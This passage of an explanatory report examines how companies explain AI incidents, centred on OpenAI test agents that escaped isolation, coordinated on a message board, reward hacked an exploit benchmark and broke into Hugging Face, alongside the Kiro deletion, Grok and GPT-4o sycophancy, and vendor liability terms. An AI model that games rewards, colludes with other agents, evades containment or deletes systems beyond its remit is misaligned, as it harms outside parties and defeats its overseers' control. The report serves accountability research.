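*Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, by contrast attributes the outage to a "malfunction" of Kiro and calls the agent's changes unauthorised. The public evidence doesn't establish this account either. If the engineer approved the deletion, or had set Kiro to act without asking, the agent may have worked as Amazon designed it.

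The two sides also disagreed about a second incident. Amazon called the claim that another event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. In its denial, Amazon disputed which division was affected without saying whether an AI tool had contributed.

### Bad advice from an old wiki

In March 2026 Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week. Fortune (2026) reported that one of them locked shoppers out of checkout for six hours. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note for a meeting about the outages. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and mentioned "Gen-AI assisted changes". Its list of contributing factors included new uses of generative AI that did not yet have fully established safeguards.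 A later Fortune article (2026), citing CNBC, adds that the reference to AI was removed from the document before the meeting.

Amazon published another rebuttal on 11 March, saying that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki", but Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI". It said its systems had allowed a "user error" to have a broader impact than it should have.

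This description contains at least four contributing factors: an outdated page, a wrong inference, an engineer who acted on it, and systems that let the mistake spread. Amazon could reasonably argue that the last mattered most. "Unrelated to AI" is a much stronger claim, and it conflicts with Amazon's own account unless the engineer would have made the same mistake after reading the wiki directly, which is possible but not something Amazon said.

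The briefing note doesn't prove that the rebuttal was false, because the note described a trend over several months while Amazon was counting incidents from a single week. Whoever removed the reference to AI may also have been correcting a mistake. Quinn (2026), who advises companies on their AWS bills, finds Amazon's reaction more revealing than the outages in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*. Quinn could not recall AWS ever publishing a demand that the newspaper correct its coverage of an ordinary outage. This suggests Amazon is unusually sensitive about the AI label, but it is not evidence about what caused the incidents.

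### Prompts, training and servers

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory. In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy Theory*, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt (its standing instructions). The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI gave the time of the change, about 3:15 a.m., but did not identify who made it.

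xAI also said that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports, and promised new checks on what employees could change. The Decoder (2025) points out that xAI had blamed an unauthorised change for another Grok incident in February. When the same thing happens twice in about three months, it matters less who made the change than why the company had not made it harder. xAI did not explain that.

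On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI said the root cause was a code update "independent of the underlying language model", according to the statement in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The update had been active for 16 hours and had brought old instructions back into use. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI identified three passages as responsible by running ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see what changes. They were a description of Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and instructions to reflect the tone of a post and to reply like a human. xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to ignore its "core values" in order to be engaging.

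These experiments are better evidence than anything Amazon published, but they don't support the claim about the model. Changing the instructions for one model can show that the instructions mattered. To show that the model didn't matter, xAI would have needed to test whether other models given the same instructions also praised Hitler. It described no such test. None of the three passages mentions Hitler, so the result also depended on how the model responded to them. Musk had written on 9 July that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", which sounds like a description of the model.

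xAI's account also leaves out some of its deliberate choices. PolitiFact reports that just before the outburst, xAI had changed Grok's public instructions and told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, a similar line remained in the revised instructions, and xAI disclosed little about how it had trained Grok.

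xAI was more open a week later about a newer model, Grok 4. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that when users asked Grok 4 for an opinion, the model reasoned that it should find out what xAI or Musk had said. xAI changed the prompt to deal with behavior it had traced to the model's reasoning, so where a company makes a fix is a poor guide to where the fault began.

OpenAI used the same quick remedy for a fault that it attributed to training. In late April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then a model used in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic: it flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the prompt within days to reduce the harm, then restored the previous version of the model. It first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In *Expanding on what we missed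 with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), it traced the causes several steps further.

The longer account starts with reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which OpenAI scores the model's responses using a set of reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

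None of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations specifically measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later wrote that this was "the wrong call".

OpenAI therefore ended its account at its own decision, made despite a warning from its testers. Willison, who had called the first explanation "relatively thin", compared the second to a good outage postmortem. The second explanation is still tentative about training. OpenAI wrote that each change "may have played a part" and did not report retraining the model without the new signal to see whether the sycophancy disappeared.

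In a failure at Anthropic, the model was easier to separate from the systems around it. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had gotten worse. In a postmortem that Willison quotes, Anthropic denied ever reducing quality because of demand and attributed the complaints to "infrastructure bugs alone". The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes three faults: some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. According to InfoQ, the routing fault affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour.

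Engineers can check an explanation like this by running the same model on correctly configured servers. It is harder to prove that the bugs "alone" were responsible, because some users may have been complaining about ordinary variation or about faults that nobody found. Anthropic also admitted that it took too long to notice the problems, so weak monitoring contributed to the harm.

The companies stopped in different places:

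| Incident | Cause the company stated | Party or component named | Question left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro, December 2025 | A misconfigured role | The user | Why did the agent choose deletion, and did anyone approve it? |
| Amazon's retail site, March 2026 | A user error that spread too far | An engineering team and Amazon's systems | Would the error have happened without the AI tool's advice? |
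| Grok, May 2025 | An unauthorised change to the prompt | An unidentified person | Who made the change, and why was review so easy to avoid? |
| Grok, July 2025 | Old instructions brought back by an update | The harness | How much did the model contribute? |
| ChatGPT, April 2025 | Training changes and a decision to release | OpenAI | Which training changes mattered? |
| Claude, August–September 2025 | Three infrastructure bugs | The systems that run the model | Do the bugs explain every complaint? |

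### The moral crumple zone

Companies and journalists blamed the people operating automated systems long before coding agents existed. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title term for cases in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for the failure of an automated system over which they had limited control. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

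One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water because their instruments were misleading, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error. Investigators also found that the control room was badly designed, and it later emerged that managers had skimped on maintenance.

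Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, and the automation handed control to pilots, two of whom had little experience of flying without it. News reports focused on the pilots' mistakes, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors. Elish accepts that the operators in both cases made serious errors, but objects that they received far more blame than their share of control justified.

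Some automated failures don't follow this pattern. In the 1980s, software faults in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, caused massive overdoses in patients, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of knowing the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the accidents became widely known. Elish expects crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has had time to investigate carefully.

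Amazon's March incident fits the idea fairly well. Like the operators at Three Mile Island, the engineer acted on wrong information from a machine. Amazon called the result user error and said AI was irrelevant. The fit is imperfect because the engineer could presumably have checked the advice, and Amazon also blamed its own systems for letting the error spread.

The other companies' accounts don't fit this pattern. If xAI's explanation of the May incident is right, whoever changed Grok's prompt had direct control over what it said, unlike an operator surprised by an automated system. In July xAI blamed old instructions, which protected the model's reputation without blaming an operator. OpenAI blamed its own decisions, and Anthropic blamed its infrastructure.

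How much blame the engineer deserves for the Kiro outage depends on what they knew. If they knew how much the role allowed and turned off approval anyway, they had a good deal of control and deserve some of the blame, but they had much less control if they did not know about the extra permissions. The phrase "broader than expected" suggests that somebody was surprised, but Amazon has not said who. A log of Kiro's requests and what the engineer approved would help settle this, but Amazon did not include one in its reply.

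## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident: competing accounts of one cause

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was much more forthcoming about this incident than Amazon was about its own. OpenAI wrote a 37-page technical report and let outside researchers read more than a thousand of the agents' transcripts. These disclosures settled most of the facts, but people who have read the same documents still emphasise different causes.

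### One company in every role

OpenAI built the models, wrote the harness, set the task and ran the agents on its own computers, which made it developer, deployer and user at once. The task came from ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 exercises in which an agent must use a particular software weakness to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop them from hacking. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but the agents got past their isolation, found one another on an improvised message board and then attacked Hugging Face.

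Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and says it never intended to release the model. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

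### What staff saw and decided

Agents began leaving messages for one another during training in May. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives the following sequence for its staff:

| Date (2026) | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team noticed an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no action |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run and a message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
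| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal service | They shut the service down, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, which also erased the board |
| 7 July | The rebuilt service was running with new restrictions | OpenAI resumed the evaluations |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI got in touch as a customer, to ask about its own data |
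| 19–21 July | A new alert led staff to the agents and then to the link with Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped ExploitGym, told Hugging Face and then told the public |
| 23–29 July | One version of the model was still running after the main shutdown | OpenAI shut down the model family on 23 July, ended training of the main model on 25 July and caught the last version on 29 July |

The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was unaware of the intrusion. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

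The advice of 27 June is the hardest decision to defend, and OpenAI doesn't explain it. An agent told to hack will set off security alarms even when it does what its developers want, so staff may have been used to discounting such alarms. But OpenAI had not meant these agents to talk to one another, and the responders had just discovered that they were. About a week later, the leaders in charge of the July response still did not know about the message board, although two groups of staff had already seen it.

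OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary posted on the same day as the technical report, omits the advice of 27 June. OpenAI was franker in the summary about some early signals, writing that they "should have" triggered an earlier response, whereas in the technical report it wrote that they "could have".

### From a security incident to misalignment

OpenAI first treated the events mainly as a security matter. In its 21 July statement, OpenAI (2026) called them a "security incident" and an "unprecedented cyber incident", and described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym. It mentioned alignment only briefly, as one of several things to strengthen.

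The security account has a practical advantage because effective isolation protects outsiders from any model, whatever that model tends to do, much as Railway's 48-hour delay protects its customers from every agent. But the account doesn't explain why agents trying to solve a puzzle attacked a company that hadn't set it. OpenAI had also already tried a security fix, yet the agents had a new message board the day after the evaluations resumed. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) argue that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

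Two security experts blamed the instructions instead. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, said that the model "was doing what it was asked", and Alan Woodward agreed, according to a forum post, *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face weren't just …*. But Wijk and colleagues found that the instructions clearly told each agent to use only the intended weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. Some agents also wrote, while working, that their actions were probably unauthorised.

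By late August OpenAI was attributing the incident mainly to misalignment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company was slowing training because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", as quoted on the blog thezvi. In its summary, OpenAI identified four patterns behind the incident: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

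Reward hacking means earning reward in training in a way the developers did not intend. OpenAI searched its old training records for it, using other models to read the agents' written reasoning, and found that it had unknowingly rewarded some cheating. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. During a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them. Unauthorised messages between agents did not become much more common overall, but serious ones, such as those that shared data, increased sharply.

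OpenAI's other main evidence concerns the test. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 22%, yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. For a single task, that is a very large difference:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up on the board.

OpenAI's models never solved 22% of the target programs, but those programs aren't necessarily impossible to break. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate from the benchmark's creators that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken in the intended way. The two figures could both be right, because OpenAI's grader checked whether an agent had the correct flag but not how the agent got it, so some of the earlier "solutions" may have been cheats.

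The same feature of the grader made the attack pointless, and by OpenAI's account the break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that a grader would check their method, so they spent the next few days looking for ways to fool a check that OpenAI had never installed.

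This is the most detailed evidence available about why the agents behaved as they did. It points to training that rewarded cheating and a test that gave agents no good way to stop, which is more informative than saying the model was misaligned. But the evidence is mostly correlational. OpenAI did not report training a comparable model without the rewarded cheats. Agents that reasoned for longer were also more likely to join the board, so the effect of an impossible task is hard to separate from the effect of a long run.

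The misalignment account is weakest at explaining why OpenAI was still running the agents in the second week of July. The company had monitors that could read the models' reasoning, but had not applied them to these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and staff had let the run continue after the alert of 27 June. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the report, describes the warning signs in training as "not that hidden" and criticizes OpenAI for blurring the difference between fixing a model and suppressing its symptoms. For instance, OpenAI found that the agents attack far less often inside its production harness, but this is evidence about the harness and does not show what training had done to the model.

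### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They had planned on two, at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August to work with more complete data. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

By one count, roughly 1,200 agents were on the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. A few refused, but those that joined gave two main reasons: it would help the group's research into cheating, and they were inclined to help their peers.

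These agents' written reasons are better evidence of motive than the PocketOS agent's "confession", because the agents wrote them down before and while they acted. A model's written reasoning may still leave out part of what drives its behaviour.

Wijk and colleagues disagree with OpenAI about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that the agents had tried to cheat by finding solutions online. The researchers concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the grader worked, since many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. If they are right, keeping the answers off the internet would not have removed the agents' main reason for the attack. Accurate information about the grader might have removed it, although the agents would then probably have cheated quietly and OpenAI would have recorded inflated scores.

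OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, covering which models took part, their instructions, actions, reasoning, and collaboration, any concealment, and, at OpenAI's request, whether ExploitGym itself had contributed. The researchers answered that it had, because an impossible task pushes agents to search widely for ways to cheat. That seems right, and it makes the benchmark's creators part of the cause. But OpenAI chose the benchmark and allowed some agents far more reasoning than its products permit.

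Everything else was out of scope, including how well the safeguards worked, how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how OpenAI had investigated and planned to respond. METR's own proposal for investigations of this kind, which it had published in July, included the questions about training and wider patterns.

Fortune reports that OpenAI limited the researchers to the events of 7–13 July. The researchers say the official period was 26 June to 13 July, though almost all their data came from 7 July or later. The advice not to stop the run therefore fell within the official dates, but none of the seven questions concerned decisions by staff. The researchers saw one transcript from before the service was rebuilt.

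They are candid about other limits:

- They could not run the main model. OpenAI said that it had closed the model to its own researchers too.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They state that, except where they say so, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.
- There was too much material for three people to read, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These analysts made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The researchers could not rule out that the analysts had deliberately misled them.
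- METR depends on good relations with AI companies. The researchers write that they were aware of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions.

The researchers took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free access to its models. Critics have objected that a report can't be called independent when the company under investigation sets the questions, can redact the text and decides whether to invite the researchers back. That is a fair objection to the word "independent" but a weaker one to the findings, since the researchers documented agents conspiring to cheat and trying to falsify their own records, which reflects badly on OpenAI's models. These limits on independence matter more for what nobody outside the company could examine.

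### The argument that "misaligned" protects the company

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, reject the focus on the model. Their article of 3 November draws on a report they wrote for Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. They argue that a model's outputs result from human decisions, because people at OpenAI set the goals and the limits. They classify the incident as a set of conventional safeguard failures, for which companies can be held accountable in the usual way. They warn that an investigator who starts by asking why the model misbehaved accepts the company's preferred view of the incident as a new and unpredictable problem, and risks "building the company's defense for it".

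This account covers the 64 days from the observation of 26 May to the last shutdown on 29 July, and lists the points at which OpenAI could have acted: the first sighting, the June alert, the restart and the slow shutdown. Its strength is that it needs no theory of how AI models work. An investigator can ask who approved the restart and what they knew, as in any case where a company finds that someone has taken control of one of its internal systems. The break-in came from runs that began after the restart of 7 July, so keeping the evaluations switched off would have prevented it whatever the agents' motives were.

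The article overstates the case in places. It links the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages to the alert of 27 June, but Wijk and colleagues counted them on a different message board that did not exist until 8 July, so the responders in June had less information than the article implies. The 64 days also include 16 after the break-in had ended. Staff still had 46 days between the first sighting and the break-in, which is long enough to support the criticism.

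Nguyen and colleagues write that there is no evidence that these agents could not be controlled. That is correct about shutting them down, which OpenAI eventually did. But the failed repair of early July is evidence that the agents could not be kept isolated while they ran. Nguyen and colleagues also give no reason for the attack itself. A company that learned only from their account would get better at stopping dangerous runs but would keep training models that make runs dangerous.

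Whether the word "misaligned" works as a defence depends on how OpenAI uses it. OpenAI admits that its own training reinforced the cheating, so its explanation does not treat the model as something separate from the company. It concedes that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings "also contributed", but it does so in the part of the summary about future plans. The part headed "Understanding the incident" covers the model's behaviour and the missing technical safeguards, and does not mention the staff who advised against stopping the run. Nguyen and colleagues are right that a reader who relied on that part alone would get the wrong list of causes.

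### Where the accounts conflict

These accounts mostly explain different things. The training evidence explains why the agents attacked Hugging Face, while the management evidence explains why nobody stopped them beforehand. Both describe but-for causes, since the break-in would not have happened if the agents had given up on impossible tasks, or if OpenAI had kept them switched off after 5 July.

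The accounts do conflict over whether OpenAI should have foreseen the incident. In its technical report, OpenAI called it an outlier caused by a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Nguyen and colleagues deny that it was unforeseeable, and the record mostly supports them. OpenAI had deliberately trained the main model to be persistent. Staff had seen agents using a message board in both May and June. Every OpenAI model had failed the 198 tasks before the incident. Agents had also used other people's Hugging Face credentials in May. OpenAI has found no evidence linking its agents' activity there in late May to the July break-in, and does not say whether staff knew about that activity at the time. The scale of the attack may well have surprised staff, but each factor behind it was already visible somewhere in the company.

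It is still not known who had put those pieces together before 7 July. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled the early signals, Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to ask, and Nguyen and colleagues had to work from what others had published. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a policy analysis, notes that no federal rule requires companies to report incidents involving internal models. Official investigations may learn more. Nguyen and colleagues list ones by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general, including California's, who has served a subpoena.

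One question for investigators is whether anyone had warned OpenAI about its training methods. IAPS cites media reports that someone had, and that the warning concerned incidents like this one. Nguyen and colleagues add that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes, though the dismissals alone don't show what managers knew about these agents. If investigators confirm that managers heard such a warning and went ahead, the rewarded cheating would be partly a management failure, and OpenAI could not use it to explain the incident without also explaining why managers went ahead.

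## How vendor terms shift losses to customers

OpenAI built, ran and used the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so no customer shared responsibility for them. But when a company sells a model or an agent, its terms of service divide future losses between vendor and customer. Most customers accept those terms by clicking a button.

### What customers agree to

OpenAI and Anthropic each have one contract for businesses and another for individuals. OpenAI replaced its May 2025 business agreement in January 2026. The newer clauses quoted in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026), part of an archive of companies' terms, keep the same exclusion of indirect losses. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, contain more rules. Anthropic's business contract is its *Commercial Terms of Service*, as posted in November 2026.

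Under both business contracts, the customer owns what the model produces and must judge whether it is fit to use. OpenAI's 2025 agreement makes the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs". Under a separate clause in OpenAI's service terms, customers decide what access and instructions an agent gets and are responsible for what it does on their behalf.

Under that phrase, a customer could argue that the agent was not acting on the customer's behalf in a case like PocketOS, where the agent carried out a deletion nobody had requested, using a key that Crane says he never gave it. Anthropic's customers have less room to argue this because they accept responsibility for "all activity" under their accounts.

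OpenAI gives businesses a warranty, an enforceable promise about quality, that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. It does not promise that outputs will be accurate or that it will correct defects. Under a contract like this, a customer with Crane's complaint about advertised safeguards could check whether the documentation had promised those safeguards. Anthropic provides its service "as is" and promises nothing about how well it works.

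OpenAI's usage policies forbid unlawful uses and attempts to bypass its safety measures. Its *Terms of Use* (2026) for individuals also forbid using output about a person to make important decisions about them, such as those on credit, housing or employment. A manager who ranked job applicants with a personal ChatGPT account would break the terms even if the model made no mistake.

Both companies leave it to customers to decide when a person should review the output. OpenAI requires oversight of agents "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", including clear instructions, limits on what the agent can do and review of its actions. It does not specify how much oversight is appropriate, so after a serious loss a vendor can cite the loss as evidence of too little oversight. Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts, so many customers would struggle to show that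 they had reviewed each action carefully.

Cloud companies use the term "shared responsibility" for a similar division of duties, in which the supplier secures its infrastructure and customers secure what they build on it. OpenAI's clause on agents sets out only the customer's duties. OpenAI promises security measures elsewhere in its business agreement, but these cover the security of the service, not whether an agent behaves as its user intended.

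A cap is the most that one party can owe the other. Both business contracts set it at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, and both exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. These limits apply to both parties but protect the vendor more, because a faulty agent can cause losses far larger than the customer paid for it, while the customer mainly owes its bill.

OpenAI gives up both protections if it was grossly negligent, meaning very seriously careless, or if it deliberately did wrong. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) confirms that the newer agreement keeps this exception to the cap. Anthropic's contract has no such exception, but its limits apply only as far as the law allows.

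Each vendor also offers business customers an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses from certain claims. The indemnities cover claims by outsiders that the service or its output infringes intellectual property, such as a copyright. The caps do not apply to them, but the exclusions are substantial. OpenAI's indemnity for output excludes cases where the customer:

- should have known that the output was likely to infringe
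- disabled or ignored a filter or safety feature
- modified the output or combined it with another company's product
- had no right to use the input
- faces a trademark claim over using the output in trade
- used output that came from a third party's offering

The exclusion for modified output could remove protection from a lot of software, because programmers routinely edit generated code and add it to larger programs. Anthropic's similar exclusion applies only to the extent that the claim arises from the change or combination. OpenAI gives no indemnity for beta services.

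Customers promise more in return. Anthropic's customers must cover third parties' claims against Anthropic that relate to the customers' inputs or to uses that break Anthropic's rules. OpenAI's 2025 agreement also includes claims about the customer's application and about "Customer Content", which means both inputs and outputs.

| | OpenAI, business (2025 agreement and current service terms) | Anthropic, business | OpenAI, individuals |
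|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for outputs | Customer alone | Customer must judge whether they are suitable | User, at their "sole risk" |
| Warranty | Service will match its documentation | None about performance | None |
| Human review | Customer evaluates outputs and oversees agents | Customer decides where it is appropriate | User reviews "as appropriate" |
| Cap | 12 months' payments | 12 months' fees | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater |
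| Stated exceptions to the cap | Gross negligence, deliberate wrongdoing, indemnities | Indemnities | None |
| Vendor's indemnity | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | None |
| Customer's indemnity | Breaches, applications, inputs and outputs | Inputs and breaches of usage rules | Organisations only: claims from any use |

### Coding tools and consumer chatbots

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 documents covering nine coding tools as they stood in February 2026. Every vendor in the comparison gives users rights in the output and leaves them responsible for whether it is correct and lawful.

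The indemnities vary more. Cursor's January 2026 terms require users to protect Anysphere from claims arising from unauthorised use, violations of the law or of other people's rights, or content they submitted. Replit asks users to cover "any loss or damage" it incurs because of their use of its platform. Read literally, that includes losses that were not the user's fault. Treude observes that vendors treat an agent's actions as the user's own, regardless of how much the agent decided for itself.

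Consumer terms also shift losses to customers. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines 21 documents governing Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT in November 2025. All six companies made users solely responsible for outputs, none accepted liability for them, and none explained how users could control what the model produced. Google was the only one without an explicit "as is" clause or an explicit ban on jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards.

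Two readers answered 59 questions about each service. In 86 cases they gave different answers or one found something the other had missed, and an adjudicator had to resolve the difference. People who only want to use a chatbot are unlikely to understand the terms better than readers working on a research project.

Mistral, the French company behind Le Chat, prohibited customers from reporting a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law required it. This clause could also affect what the public learns about incidents, because a customer who reported one voluntarily would break the contract.

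Both studies analyse the terms vendors wrote, not how disputes ended, so they are good evidence of what vendors want customers to accept but not of how often vendors avoid paying.

### A $2 million deletion

Suppose a business pays $24,000 a year for an agent, and the agent destroys data worth $2 million. To recover the loss, the business first has to identify something the vendor did wrong. That is difficult if the business accepted the service "as is" and agreed to supervise the agent, though it might rely on a promise in the documentation or a general legal duty of care.

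The customer then has to show that the contract allows it to recover this kind of loss. Anthropic's exclusion of indirect losses mentions lost data. A customer could argue that rebuilding the data is a direct cost and therefore still counts. If that argument fails, the customer recovers nothing. If it succeeds, the cap limits the payment to the previous year's fees:

$24,000 ÷ $2,000,000 = 1.2%

The customer therefore bears at least $1,976,000, unless an insurer covers some of it.

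An indemnity for intellectual property does not help, because the customer has lost its own data and no outsider is alleging infringement. Other events with the same $2 million cost would have very different results:

| Event | Result under the contract |
|---|---|
| The agent deletes the customer's data | The vendor owes at most $24,000 |
| The agent deletes the data and a court finds the vendor grossly negligent | OpenAI could owe the full $2 million. Anthropic would still owe at most $24,000, unless the law overrides its cap |
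| The customer's own clients sue it over the deleted records | The indemnity does not apply, and the vendor owes the customer at most $24,000 |
| A copyright owner sues the customer over the agent's output and wins | The vendor pays $2 million, unless an exclusion applies |
| Outsiders sue the vendor and win because of a use that broke its rules | The customer owes the vendor $2 million, unless an exclusion applies |

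The last row shows that a customer that pays $24,000 a year could owe more than 80 times that amount, depending on whether it broke a rule.

PocketOS used Anthropic's model through Cursor, which added a layer of contracts. A liability cap based on fees would depend on what PocketOS paid for Cursor, probably a small sum compared with the cost of losing a production database. If Anysphere, which makes Cursor, buys from Anthropic on standard terms, its own claim against Anthropic would be capped separately.

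### From a broken rule to "misuse"

Under OpenAI's 2025 business agreement, a customer that breaks a usage rule may lose access to the service, must cover third parties' claims over the breach, and loses its protection from liability for indirect losses. A vendor therefore has a financial reason to look for a breach after an incident. Finding one also lets the vendor attribute the harm to misuse of the product.

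OpenAI gave that explanation in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* (2025) reports. His family sued in August. They alleged that ChatGPT had guided him on a method and offered to help write a suicide note, according to Carrier Management (2025).

In its November response, quoted by Futurism, OpenAI argued that if anything could count as a cause, the harm resulted "in whole or in part" from Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". OpenAI said Raine had broken its terms by using ChatGPT while underage. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that the company also relied on its ban on using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

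The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and said OpenAI was blaming Raine for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

Lawyers commonly list every available defence in a first answer, so OpenAI's list of terms for misuse does not show which one it considers strongest. "Unforeseeable" is the hardest to reconcile with its other arguments, because a company that bans a use has already foreseen it. The ban is also so broad that almost anyone who seeks help from ChatGPT while planning self-harm could be breaking it, so a breach is poor evidence of whether the product contributed.

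OpenAI's better evidence is its claim that ChatGPT directed Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, reported in MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). If that is right, ChatGPT did not simply encourage him. But repeated referrals also suggest that it was detecting signs of danger, so it matters what else it wrote and why the conversations continued. OpenAI says the complaint quoted the chats selectively, but the public cannot check this because OpenAI filed the full transcripts under seal.

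OpenAI announced parental controls after the family sued, including alerts when ChatGPT detects that a teenager may be in distress. Both OpenAI and Amazon, which added safeguards after the Kiro outage, blamed a user but also changed what users could do. The parental controls are not an admission of fault, but they show that OpenAI could do more about this kind of use than forbid it.

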